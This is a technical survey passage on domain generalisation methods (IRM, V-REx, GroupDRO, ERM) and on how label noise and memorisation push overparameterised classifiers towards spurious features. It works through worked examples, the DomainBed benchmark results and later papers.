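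$$\min_f\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\mathcal{R}_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathcal{R}_1(f),\dots,\mathcal{R}_m(f)\right)$$

V-REx rewards a model that does equally well everywhere, even if it has to do worse on the easier domains to get there.

### ColoredMNIST with two training domains

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced ColoredMNIST to two binary features, shape and colour, which makes the penalties easy to calculate. The label and both features are coded as −1 or +1. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training domains, so the average label for a given shape is 0.5 times the shape's value. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, so the average label for a given colour is 0.6 times the colour's value in the first domain and 0.8 times in the second, and no single multiple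 is right for both.

The table compares the best predictor that uses only colour with the best one that uses only shape. Risk is half the mean squared error. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| | 0.7 × colour | 0.5 × shape |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, 80% domain | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Risk, 90% domain | 0.185 | 0.375 |
| IRMv1 penalty before multiplying by λ | 0.0098 | 0 |
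| V-REx penalty before multiplying by β | 0.0049 | 0 |
| Risk, test domain | 1.305 | 0.375 |

ERM selects colour, because colour's total training risk is 0.51 and shape's is 0.75. GroupDRO with domains as groups would also select colour, because colour's risk in its worse training domain is 0.325, below shape's 0.375. IRMv1 selects shape once λ exceeds about 24, and V-REx does so once β exceeds about 49. The only evidence against colour is the difference between the domains, which pooling their data would remove.

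In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment with real digit images, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test domain. A model given only greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, scored 73.0% on the test domain.

The comparison was uneven because, according to Kamath and colleagues, the settings for IRMv1 came from a search that used accuracy on the test domain, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. When they drew random settings for both, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss. But choosing among those models by their performance on the training domains would have selected one that did worse on the test domain than always predicting zero.

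### Too few domains

With many spurious features, some combination of them may look stable across the training domains even though each feature varies. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this happens. In their model, every feature is the label times some strength, plus Gaussian noise. The strength is the same in every domain for invariant features and varies between domains for spurious ones. They assumed unlimited data, so the failures they found are not caused by small samples.

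In an example with two training domains, two spurious features each have noise of variance 1. Their strengths are 1 and 2 in the first domain, and 2 and 1 in the second. Either feature alone would incur a penalty, but their sum has strength 3 and variance 2 in both domains. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, which satisfies the IRM constraint. The sum also predicts the label with 98% accuracy, against 84% for an invariant feature of strength 1, so IRM would use the sum. Adding a third domain in which both strengths were 2 would rule out the sum.

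In general, a combination of spurious features has one adjustable coefficient per feature and must satisfy one linear equation per domain. A solution exists if there are at least as many spurious features as domains and the domains' strengths are linearly independent. For linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the invariant predictor is the optimum of IRM if and only if there are more training domains than spurious features. ColoredMNIST meets this condition, with two domains and one spurious feature. PACS has only three training domains once one is held out, and its images surely differ in more than two misleading ways.

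Their result for non-linear models is more negative. In high dimensions, nearly all the examples from a domain lie in a thin region around its centre. A flexible model can rely on invariant features alone inside those regions and on all features outside them. Its penalty is close to zero because almost no training examples fall outside the regions. In a sufficiently different test domain, nearly all examples fall outside them, so the model behaves like ERM. The proof shows that such a model exists and scores well on the penalised objective, but not that training would find it. The same arguments apply to V-REx.

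### Zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that more domains need not cure. The IRMv1 penalty tests one number per domain, whereas invariance requires the average label to match for every value of the features. With the squared loss, the penalty is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}_e\left[\Phi(x)\,(\Phi(x)-y)\right]=0$$

in each domain. Overconfidence on some examples can cancel underconfidence on others.

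In their counterexample, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other, so shape is now the stronger feature. The table gives the average label and two models' predictions when the shape is +1.

| | Colour is +1 | Colour is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average label, 80% domain | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| Average label, 75% domain | 0.929 | 0.500 |
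| Invariant model | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.956 | 0.294 |

The IRMv1 solution is slightly overconfident in the first column and underconfident in the second, in both domains. When each column's error is weighted by the column's frequency and prediction, the errors cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero. The solution also has lower training risk than the invariant model, so IRMv1 selects it. When colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the IRMv1 solution has a risk of 0.38, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant model. A stronger penalty made the model rely on colour more than ERM does.

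Adding more training domains, however many, would not remove this solution if colour agreed with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. A domain where colour predicts the label poorly would help. With neural networks on the corresponding digit images, the damage was smaller, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

Even a truly invariant predictor may be the wrong choice. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two invariant predictors, one of which has slightly lower risk than the other in every training domain but higher risk in the worst unseen domain. IRM selects this predictor because it can compare their risks only in the training domains.

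### Domains that differ too little, or in the wrong way

Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they give no information about which features are stable, and domains that differ only slightly give little. If colour agreed with the label 84% and 86% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, both penalties on the colour predictor would be 25 times smaller, and λ would have to exceed about 600 for IRMv1 to select shape over colour. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proposed a variant of V-REx that uses the square root of the variance as its penalty, which would shrink only fivefold in this example.

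A very large λ also causes trouble, because even an invariant feature seems to vary between domains in finite samples. With 1,000 images per domain, the measured agreement between shape and label has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of two points between domains is about what chance would produce for shape as well. Kamath and colleagues showed how sensitive the exact constraint is. They took three domains in which it selects the invariant model and shifted the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point to mimic sampling error. The only remaining solution was to predict zero for every input.

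V-REx penalises any difference in risk between domains, even one that arises only because one domain has noisier labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong in one domain and 25% in another, a model that recognises every digit has unequal risks, and V-REx pushes it to do worse on the cleaner domain. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this and consider IRM the better choice when noise differs between domains. That is right for a numerical target whose errors average to zero. But flipping class labels changes the average label. With labels coded as ±1, the average is 0.8 times the true label in the first domain and 0.5 times in the second, so IRM's condition fails as well.

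Finally, domains can differ only in their inputs, with the same image having the same label in every domain. A model that uses the whole image is then already invariant, and IRM gives no reason to prefer a different one. Krueger and colleagues argue that V-REx can still help by making a model attend to kinds of input that are rare in training.

### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing them under equal conditions. The first release covered nine methods, including ERM, IRM and GroupDRO but not V-REx, and seven datasets: ColoredMNIST, RotatedMNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet.

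For each method and held-out domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, trained a model with each and selected one. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 trained networks in all. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for selecting its settings, and they reported results under three such rules:

- Training-domain validation selects the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
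- Leave-one-domain-out validation withholds each training domain in turn, selects the settings that do best on the withheld domains and retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation selects on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not consider this a valid way to benchmark, because nobody has such data in practice, and included it only to show what better selection might achieve.

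The table gives average accuracy under the first and third rules. CORAL and MMD are older methods that make the distribution of features similar across domains.

| Method | All datasets, training-domain validation | All datasets, test-domain validation | ColoredMNIST, training-domain validation | ColoredMNIST, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
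| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Their ERM also beat the best published results on PACS (85.7% against 84.5%), VLCS and OfficeHome, which they credited to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. Augmentation can have some of the same effect as an invariance penalty, since randomly changing an image's colours makes colour a less useful feature.

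The ColoredMNIST scores are averages over all three choices of held-out domain. A model that follows colour when the 10% domain is held out scores about 10%. In the other two cases, the 10% domain is in the training data and colour is nearly useless overall, so the model relies on shape and scores about 75%. The average is 53%, close to what every method achieved under training-domain validation. IRM beat ERM by 12 points under test-domain validation, so it can find the invariant solution, but only when its settings are chosen using data from the held-out domain. On the other six datasets, it averaged 1.8 points below ERM, even with test-domain validation.

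### The replies

One objection is that the selection rule decided the outcome. On held-out data from ColoredMNIST's two usual training domains, a colour model scores 85% and a shape model 75%, so training-domain validation will reject the shape model, which is the one IRM is meant to find. This is a fair criticism of the rule, but it doesn't make IRM a practical method, since IRM came with no better rule. Leave-one-domain-out validation lowered ColoredMNIST accuracy further, to 34.2% for ERM and 36.3% for IRM. With two training domains, each trial model is trained on only one, so its training data contain no evidence that colour's relationship to the label varies.

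Another objection is that in every DomainBed dataset except ColoredMNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves noted. IRM has least to offer in this situation. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that invariance penalties don't help on the usual benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about data with a known spurious feature that varies between domains.

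A third reply is to accept the result and explain it. Qiao and Low cite Kirichenko and colleagues and Rosenfeld and colleagues, who argued in separate 2022 papers that the features ERM learns may already be good enough. That would fit the success of methods such as RAD, which retrain only the last layer.

*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds do not reproduce its published results, because they generate different settings. DomainBed's exact figures are therefore hard to check, although other groups' benchmarks have since supported the same general conclusion.

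### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

ERM remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternative training objectives on motion-sensor data in two settings. None significantly beat ERM in either setting, and several were significantly worse in one. The best alternative, ERM++, is a refined version of ERM, and its gain of 0.8 points was not significant. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed's finding as its reason for running a similar check on models that combine several kinds of input.

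New methods still report gains, but often against old baselines. The PACS comparison in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) takes its figures from earlier papers, with 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM. Rerunning the methods can change the comparison. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ERM on TerraIncognita with IB-ERM, which adds a penalty on surplus information in the features. The published figures were 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for IB-ERM, but the paper's own runs gave 49.0% and 50.3%, reducing IB-ERM's lead from about ten points to about one.

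The pretrained network now makes a bigger difference than the training objective, at least on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used plain ERM to train a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned web images. The classifier's average accuracy was between 95.0% and 98.6%, depending on the size of the network. The paper's own method added 0.1 points with the middle-sized network and nothing with the largest. CLIP's training data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so holding out one of the PACS styles no longer guarantees that the style is new to the model.

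## 2024: Why label noise pushes a model towards the spurious feature

Invariance penalties had failed to beat ERM on the usual benchmarks, so Qiao and Low looked for conditions under which ERM ought to do worse, and proposed label noise. They argue that a model with enough parameters can fit every training label, right or wrong, and that it favours the features that make this easiest. Wrong labels make the fitting harder whichever feature the model relies on, but slightly more so for the invariant feature.

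### A classifier with more weights than examples

The analysis concerns a linear classifier with $n$ training examples and $d$ inputs, where $d$ is much larger than $n$. Each input has an invariant, a spurious and a nuisance part, and the classifier gives each part its own weights:

$$f(x)=w_{\mathrm{inv}}\cdot x_{\mathrm{inv}}+w_{\mathrm{spu}}\cdot x_{\mathrm{spu}}+w_{\mathrm{nui}}\cdot x_{\mathrm{nui}}$$

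The nuisance part is Gaussian noise unrelated to the label, and it makes up nearly all of the dimensions. The classifier trains on pooled data without domain labels.

With more dimensions than examples, infinitely many choices of $w$ fit every label, and the training algorithm determines which one the model ends up with. Qiao and Low rely on a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues. If some linear classifier fits all the labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss produces weights that behave after $t$ steps like

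$$w(t)=w^*\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The direction of $w(t)$ therefore approaches that of $w^*$, which is the solution of

$$\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

with labels coded as ±1. In words, $w^*$ has the smallest norm of all the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent thus favours small weights even when nobody adds a penalty for large ones.

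### The cost of memorising one example

If the invariant and spurious features don't predict the given label for example $i$, the classifier can still fit that label by adding a multiple of the example's own nuisance vector, $\beta\tilde y_i x_{\mathrm{nui},i}$, to its nuisance weights. This hardly changes the predictions on other examples, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles (in 3,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.02).

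If each nuisance feature has variance $\sigma^2$, a nuisance vector has a squared length of about $d_{\mathrm{nui}}\sigma^2$. Because the vectors are nearly at right angles, their contributions to the squared norm simply add up, and each memorised example costs

$$C=\beta^2 d_{\mathrm{nui}}\sigma^2$$

Memorising an example takes a smaller change to the classifier's weights when there are more nuisance features. The added term raises the example's margin by $\beta d_{\mathrm{nui}}\sigma^2$, so raising it by $c$ takes a smaller $\beta$ as $d_{\mathrm{nui}}$ grows, and the squared norm of the added term is $c^2/(d_{\mathrm{nui}}\sigma^2)$.

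### Counting the memorised examples

Qiao and Low compare an invariant classifier, which puts no weight on the spurious features, with a spurious classifier, which puts no weight on the invariant features. Each memorises the examples it misclassifies using its own features. In the running example, with 1,000 photographs and γ = 0.95, the counts are as follows.

| Noise level η | Memorised by the invariant classifier | Memorised by the spurious classifier | Difference |
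|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 275 | 25 |

At 10% noise, the invariant classifier has to memorise the 100 mislabelled photographs. The spurious classifier has to memorise the 95 mislabelled majority photographs and the 45 correctly labelled minority ones, the same 140 that cause trouble for loss-based reweighting. Both have to memorise the 95, so the difference comes from the minority group, where 45 correct labels favour the bird and 5 wrong labels favour the background. Each wrong label in the minority group reduces the invariant classifier's advantage by two photographs, because the spurious classifier has one fewer to memorise and the invariant classifier has one more.

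In general the invariant classifier memorises $n\eta$ examples and the spurious one $n(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+n\gamma\eta$. The difference is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)-n(1-\gamma)\eta=n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

This is the invariant classifier's advantage, measured in examples it need not memorise. Against it stands the possibility that the spurious feature is simpler to use and needs smaller weights. Let $A_{\mathrm{inv}}$ be the squared norm of the invariant classifier's weights on the invariant features, and $A_{\mathrm{spu}}$ that of the spurious classifier's weights on the spurious features. Theorem 4.2 in Qiao and Low's paper says that if

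$$A_{\mathrm{inv}}-A_{\mathrm{spu}}\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

then with high probability the spurious classifier's total norm is no larger than the invariant classifier's. The proof adds the memorisation cost to each side and compares.

Suppose the left-hand side equals 30$C$ in the running example at every noise level. With clean labels, the invariant classifier has the smaller norm because its advantage is 50$C$. It still has the smaller norm at 10% noise. The two norms are equal at 20% noise, and at 25% the spurious classifier has the smaller norm, although the photographs and the strength of the spurious correlation have not changed.

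In the formula, adding label noise also has the same effect as strengthening the spurious correlation. The advantage with γ = 0.95 and 25% noise is the same as with γ = 0.975 and no noise, as if the wrong labels had halved the minority group. The advantage disappears as γ approaches 1, because the spurious feature is then right on every training example. It also disappears as η approaches 0.5, where the labels of a two-class problem carry no information about either feature. The advantage grows in proportion to $n$, so Qiao and Low conclude that collecting more data gradually repairs the harm.

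In the paper's setting, label noise does no harm when data is unlimited. The paper shows that for a noise rate η below 0.5, minimising the expected loss on noisy labels produces a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 1 − η, so its most likely class is always correct. Noise pushes the model towards the spurious feature only when the sample is small enough to memorise.

### The simulation

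Qiao and Low tested the argument on artificial data with 1,000 examples, five invariant features, five spurious features and 3,000 nuisance features. They set γ to 0.99, which leaves ten minority examples. They gave the invariant and spurious features the same variance so that neither kind was noisier. The model was logistic regression with a small L2 penalty.

With clean labels, the classifier made almost no errors on minority test examples, despite seeing only ten in training. As the noise level rose, its error increased steeply on minority examples and much less on majority examples. In a version with one invariant and one spurious feature, the decision boundary tilted further towards the spurious feature as noise increased. More data at a fixed noise level reduced the error on both groups. These results held when a random linear projection mixed the features, so they do not depend on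 each kind of feature having its own inputs.

They also measured the norms. The spurious classifier had the larger norm with clean labels and tended to have the smaller one under noise, as the theorem suggests, while the classifier that could use all the features came closer to the spurious one. This comparison is less firm than the error rates. At 10% noise, the invariant classifier should have to memorise about 100 examples and the spurious one about 108, so the ranking depends on a small difference in how much each memorises. Because of the L2 penalty, these weights also may not be the minimum-norm solution in the theorem.

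Qiao and Low conclude from the norms that an L2 penalty may not protect ERM when labels are noisy, because it favours small weights and the spurious solution has them. Such a penalty had helped GroupDRO on clean labels.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem compares two extreme classifiers, but Qiao and Low acknowledge that training need not produce either. A classifier that uses the spurious feature and a little of the invariant one may have a smaller norm than both, and they think this is likely in practice. Their condition is therefore enough to show that ERM will not produce the purely invariant classifier, but not to show how much ERM will rely on the spurious feature or how many errors it will make. The model may still rely on the spurious feature when the condition fails.

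Both sides of the inequality can also change with the noise. The proof uses the same $\beta$, and so the same $C$, for every memorised example and both classifiers. But when a feature pushes an example the wrong way, the example needs a larger correction if the weight on that feature is larger. Wrong labels reduce the weight that a feature should have.

A special case of the running example shows that this matters. The bird and the background are each a single feature with the value −1 or +1. Each photograph also has a nuisance vector in 3,000 dimensions, with a squared length of 100, exactly at right angles to every other photograph's. The minimum-norm classifier then has a margin of exactly 1 on every training photograph, and its weights can be calculated directly. The last two columns show its expected error on new photographs.

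| Noise level η | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 2% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 17% | 31% |

Label noise multiplies the weights on the bird and the background by 1 − 2η, so their ratio stays the same and the boundary doesn't tilt. Noise still reduces accuracy much more on minority photographs. Their backgrounds favour the wrong class, which leaves a small margin. The nuisance weights left over from memorisation add a random amount to every prediction, and this is more likely to change the predicted class when the margin is small.

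A steep rise in minority error therefore does not by itself prove that the model has come to rely more on the spurious feature. The tilted boundaries in Qiao and Low's simulation are better evidence. The simulated features varied from example to example, so many examples could lie well beyond the margin and have no influence on the clean solution, which is probably why noise could change the solution's direction. Qiao and Low also report that $A_{\mathrm{inv}}-A_{\mathrm{spu}}$ changed relatively little with noise in the simulation. The claim that noise makes the condition easier to satisfy depends on this observation as well as the theorem.

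The theorem assumes that the invariant features separate the classes perfectly before noise is added, and that the spurious feature is the simpler one, meaning that $A_{\mathrm{spu}}$ is no larger than $A_{\mathrm{inv}}$. Sand is plausibly simpler to recognise than a camel, but Qiao and Low point out that in CelebA gender may be harder to learn than hair colour. In that case, the theorem gives no reason to expect label noise to push the model towards the spurious feature. For real images, the gap between $A_{\mathrm{spu}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is unknown, so the second assumption cannot be checked in advance.

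Finally, the theorem assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. The counting argument also extends to noise that differs between groups, for which Jo and colleagues give each group its own noise level. The mislabelled majority examples still cancel, so the advantage becomes $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta_{\mathrm{min}})$, where $\eta_{\mathrm{min}}$ is the noise level in the minority group. If 60% of the minority labels in the running example are wrong and all the majority labels are right, only 3% of all labels are wrong, yet the invariant classifier has to memorise 30 photographs and the spurious one only 20. Even a low overall noise level can therefore favour the spurious classifier if the errors fall mainly on unusual examples, which are the ones people tend to mislabel.

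### Failure with clean labels

ERM can fail without label noise. The counting argument comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which examined why larger models did worse on minority groups even when training gave those groups extra weight. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit the whole training set had worst-group errors above 60%.

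In the linear model, the invariant feature is noisy and the spurious feature is almost exact. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, so its squared norm grows with their number. A classifier that uses the invariant feature has to memorise a fixed share of all $n$ examples, so its squared norm grows with $n$. At the lowest level of feature noise the theorem allows, the invariant feature points to the wrong class about 16% of the time. On 1,000 photographs with 50 in the minority, the invariant classifier would have to memorise about 160 and the spurious classifier 50.

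Noise in the invariant feature differs from label noise because it is enough by itself to leave the spurious classifier with fewer examples to memorise. Label noise makes both features less predictive, and the invariant classifier still has fewer examples to memorise, so Qiao and Low need the spurious feature to be simpler as well. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the minimum-norm classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds, but only under demanding conditions. The minority can be at most one example in 2,001 and must contain at least 100 examples, so the training set must have more than 200,000.

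Their analysis led them to downsample the majority. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training data, and a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why ERM fails even when the invariant feature is perfectly predictive and the labels are clean. ERM should not fail in the simplest case, where the invariant feature equals the label and the spurious feature is +1 or −1. A majority example then has the margin $w_{\mathrm{inv}}+w_{\mathrm{spu}}$ and a minority example has the margin $w_{\mathrm{inv}}-w_{\mathrm{spu}}$. The smallest-norm weights that make both margins at least 1 are $w_{\mathrm{inv}}=1$ and $w_{\mathrm{spu}}=0$, however rare the minority is.

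Real data differ because larger datasets contain harder examples. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to classify a dataset with a linear model grew with its size. Fitting the few minority examples with invariant features therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset that way, and it is cheaper to let the spurious feature handle the majority. If $r$ is the ratio of the two norms, the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

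$$1-2\sqrt r\ \le\ w_{\mathrm{spu}}\ \le\ \frac1r-1$$

For $r$ = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6, and for $r$ = 0.9 it is at most about 0.11. This imbalance is called a geometric skew, and Qiao and Low say that label noise intensifies it.

It also qualifies the claim that more data helps. In Theorem 4.2, the right-hand side grows with $n$ while the left-hand side appears fixed. But if the norm of the invariant weights grows with the dataset, as it did on real images, the left-hand side grows too, and the theorem does not establish which side grows faster. The simulation could not reveal this problem because its invariant features were so simple.

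Nagarajan and colleagues found another cause in the training process. Even where the minimum-norm solution ignores the spurious feature, the first steps of gradient descent give that feature some weight, because it agrees with most labels. Its influence relative to the invariant feature then shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. To isolate this effect, they copied the majority images until they outnumbered the minority images ten to one. Exact copies leave the minimum-norm solution unchanged, yet neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

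In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) gave an example in which the spurious feature agreed with 90% of the labels and was five times as strong as the invariant one. Without nuisance features, the model used the spurious feature first but had to switch to the invariant one to fit the other 10%. When nuisance features were added, the model could memorise those examples instead, so it didn't have to switch. They prove that in the limit of a large dataset, with a strong enough spurious feature, a model that memorises in this way follows the spurious feature on every new example. A feature that strong needs very little weight, so $A_{\mathrm{spu}}$ in Qiao and Low's condition is tiny. Label noise makes the condition easier to meet, but some datasets meet it without any noise.

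### When the nuisance features shift as well

Qiao and Low assume that nuisance features look the same in training and testing. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They asked whether label noise could reverse the common finding that models with higher in-domain accuracy usually have higher out-of-domain accuracy too.

In the linear analysis, the change of domain affects only features irrelevant to the class, called nuisance features. A model that has memorised wrong labels gives weight to many of them. If their averages shift in a direction that opposes those weights, many small changes add up to a wrong prediction. The theorem's lower bound on the error rises with the number of nuisance features the model uses and with the smallest weight it gives them.

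In their linear simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-domain accuracy but lowered out-of-domain accuracy, because at a fixed noise level a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. This is consistent with Qiao and Low's simulation, where the shift changed how often the spurious feature agreed with the label but left the nuisance features unchanged. More data should help when group proportions change, but it is less reliable for a new domain in which incidental details of the images change too.

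Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. Without label noise, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rose together. With label noise added at a probability of 0.5, the relationship became negative among networks that fitted every training label. It stayed positive, but weaker, among networks that did not fit every label because they were stopped early, regularised more strongly or made smaller. This is good evidence from real images that memorisation causes much of the harm, although the noise was far heavier than in most datasets.

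The reversal is a further problem for training-domain validation, which already favoured colour over shape on ColoredMNIST. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proved for a regression model that some reliance on a spurious feature can improve in-domain accuracy even without label noise.

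## 2024: Invariance methods under injected noise, in theory and on benchmarks

If wrong labels weaken ERM, a method that resists memorising them should gain an advantage over it as the noise rises. Qiao and Low argued that the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties have this resistance, and tested the idea by adding label noise to standard datasets. The penalties helped a great deal on ColoredMNIST but hardly at all on real images and text.

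### A factor that reverses the gradient step

Take one training example with the label $y=1$. Let $\varphi$ be the model's output before its conversion to a probability, and $\sigma(\varphi)=1/(1+e^{-\varphi})$ the probability that the model gives to the label. ERM always pushes $\varphi$ upwards, because the logistic loss keeps falling as $\varphi$ grows. Qiao and Low showed that if a domain consisted of this example alone, the IRMv1 gradient would be the ERM gradient multiplied by

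$$\alpha(\varphi)=1+2\lambda\varphi\left[\sigma(\varphi)+\varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)(1-\sigma(\varphi))-1\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. When $\alpha$ is negative, the step reverses and training makes the model less confident in the label.

| Output φ | Probability of the label | α for λ = 1 | α for λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 2.86 | 186.5 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.74 | −25.0 |
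| 1 | 73% | 0.86 | −13.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.36 | 37.3 |

A weak penalty only slows the fit, because $\alpha$ never becomes negative when $\lambda$ is below about 3.8. With $\lambda$ = 100, the step reverses once $\varphi$ passes 0.01, so the output tends to stall where the model gives the label barely more than a 50% chance. Qiao and Low report that $\lambda$ usually had to exceed 100 for good results on datasets like ColoredMNIST.

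The reversal ends when the bracket reaches zero, at $\varphi\sigma(\varphi)=1$, or $\varphi\approx1.28$, a probability of 78%. Beyond that point the bracket is positive for any $\lambda$, and the penalty speeds up the fit. With $\lambda$ = 100, the example adds about 0.69 to the IRMv1 objective near $\varphi=0$, 8.0 at $\varphi=1.28$ and only 0.12 at $\varphi=5$. The penalty is therefore a barrier to memorisation but does not limit confidence once an example is past it, and a memorised example adds less to the objective than one stuck in front of the barrier.

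Correctly labelled examples face the same barrier. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can cross it, because many examples then push the same weights in the same direction. They also observed that the loss of their best IRM models usually oscillated instead of converging.

### From one example to a whole domain

The real penalty does not apply to examples one at a time. It squares an average over the $n_e$ examples of a domain:

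$$\lambda G_e^2,\qquad G_e=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i(\sigma(\varphi_i)-y_i)\,\varphi_i$$

Qiao and Low write out this average in their appendix but then simplify to a single example. If we keep the average, the factor for an example with $y_i=1$ is

$$\alpha_i=1+2\lambda G_e\left(1-\varphi_i\sigma(\varphi_i)\right)$$

The point $\varphi\approx1.28$ still matters, but whether a step reverses now also depends on $G_e$, which is shared by all the examples in a domain. A negative $G_e$ means the model is underconfident in that domain as a whole. If $G_e$ is zero, the penalty has no effect on any example, however badly the model has overfitted it.

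Suppose 25% of a domain's labels are wrong, and the model recognises every digit with 75% confidence. Its outputs are then 1.10 in favour of correct labels and 1.10 against wrong ones, and $G_e$ is exactly zero. If the model starts to fit the wrong labels on 1% of the domain's images, moving their outputs from −1.10 to 0, $G_e$ falls to about −0.008. With $\lambda$ = 100, the factor becomes −1.1 for the other mislabelled images and 0.7 for correctly labelled images. The penalty thus discourages further memorisation while still letting the model learn from correct labels. This supports IRMv1 more strongly than the one-example analysis does.

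The penalty makes memorisation slower and harder but does not rule it out, because multiplying all the outputs by a suitable common factor brings $G_e$ back to zero. Such a factor exists for any model that still gets some training labels wrong, provided that its outputs favour the given labels on average. A model can therefore memorise more and more wrong labels without a penalty if its overall confidence rises in step and the same factor suits every domain. The same factor may well suit every domain in these experiments, since the noise level is the same in all of them.

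For V-REx, the analysis uses domain averages from the start. In the version that averages the training risks instead of adding them, the penalty multiplies the ERM gradient of domain $e$ by

$$1+2\beta(\mathcal{R}_e-\bar{\mathcal{R}})$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{R}}$ is the mean risk over the training domains. With $\beta$ = 100, a domain whose risk is 0.01 below the mean has a factor of −1, so training undoes some of what the model has learned there. Qiao and Low reason that memorising an image lowers the risk only in its own domain, which makes that domain a target for this unlearning. But if memorisation proceeds at the same pace everywhere, the risks stay equal and V-REx offers no resistance.

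ERM, GroupDRO and Mixup (a 2017 method that trains on blends of two examples) have no comparable term. GroupDRO may still memorise more slowly at first, because it concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

### ColoredMNIST

For ColoredMNIST, Qiao and Low trained a small network from scratch for 5,000 steps, without data augmentation or early stopping. They tested it on the domain where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. They measured memorisation as the share of mislabelled training images for which the model predicted the wrong label it was given.

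| Method | Accuracy, η = 0 | η = 5% | η = 10% | η = 15% | η = 25% | Memorised, η = 10% | Memorised, η = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1% | 89.2% | 77.8% | 63.1% | 39.5% | 31.7% | 74.5% |
| Mixup | 97.3% | 90.8% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 24.7% | 22.1% | 77.7% |
| GroupDRO | 97.3% | 91.1% | 84.5% | 74.9% | 48.3% | 15.7% | 54.5% |
| IRM | 96.8% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 16.6% | 26.8% |
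| V-REx | 96.7% | 90.9% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 57.8% | 16.6% | 41.2% |

Without noise, the methods perform equally well. At 25% noise, IRM's accuracy is 34 points higher than ERM's. IRM's accuracy varied a lot between trials (standard error 9 points), but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

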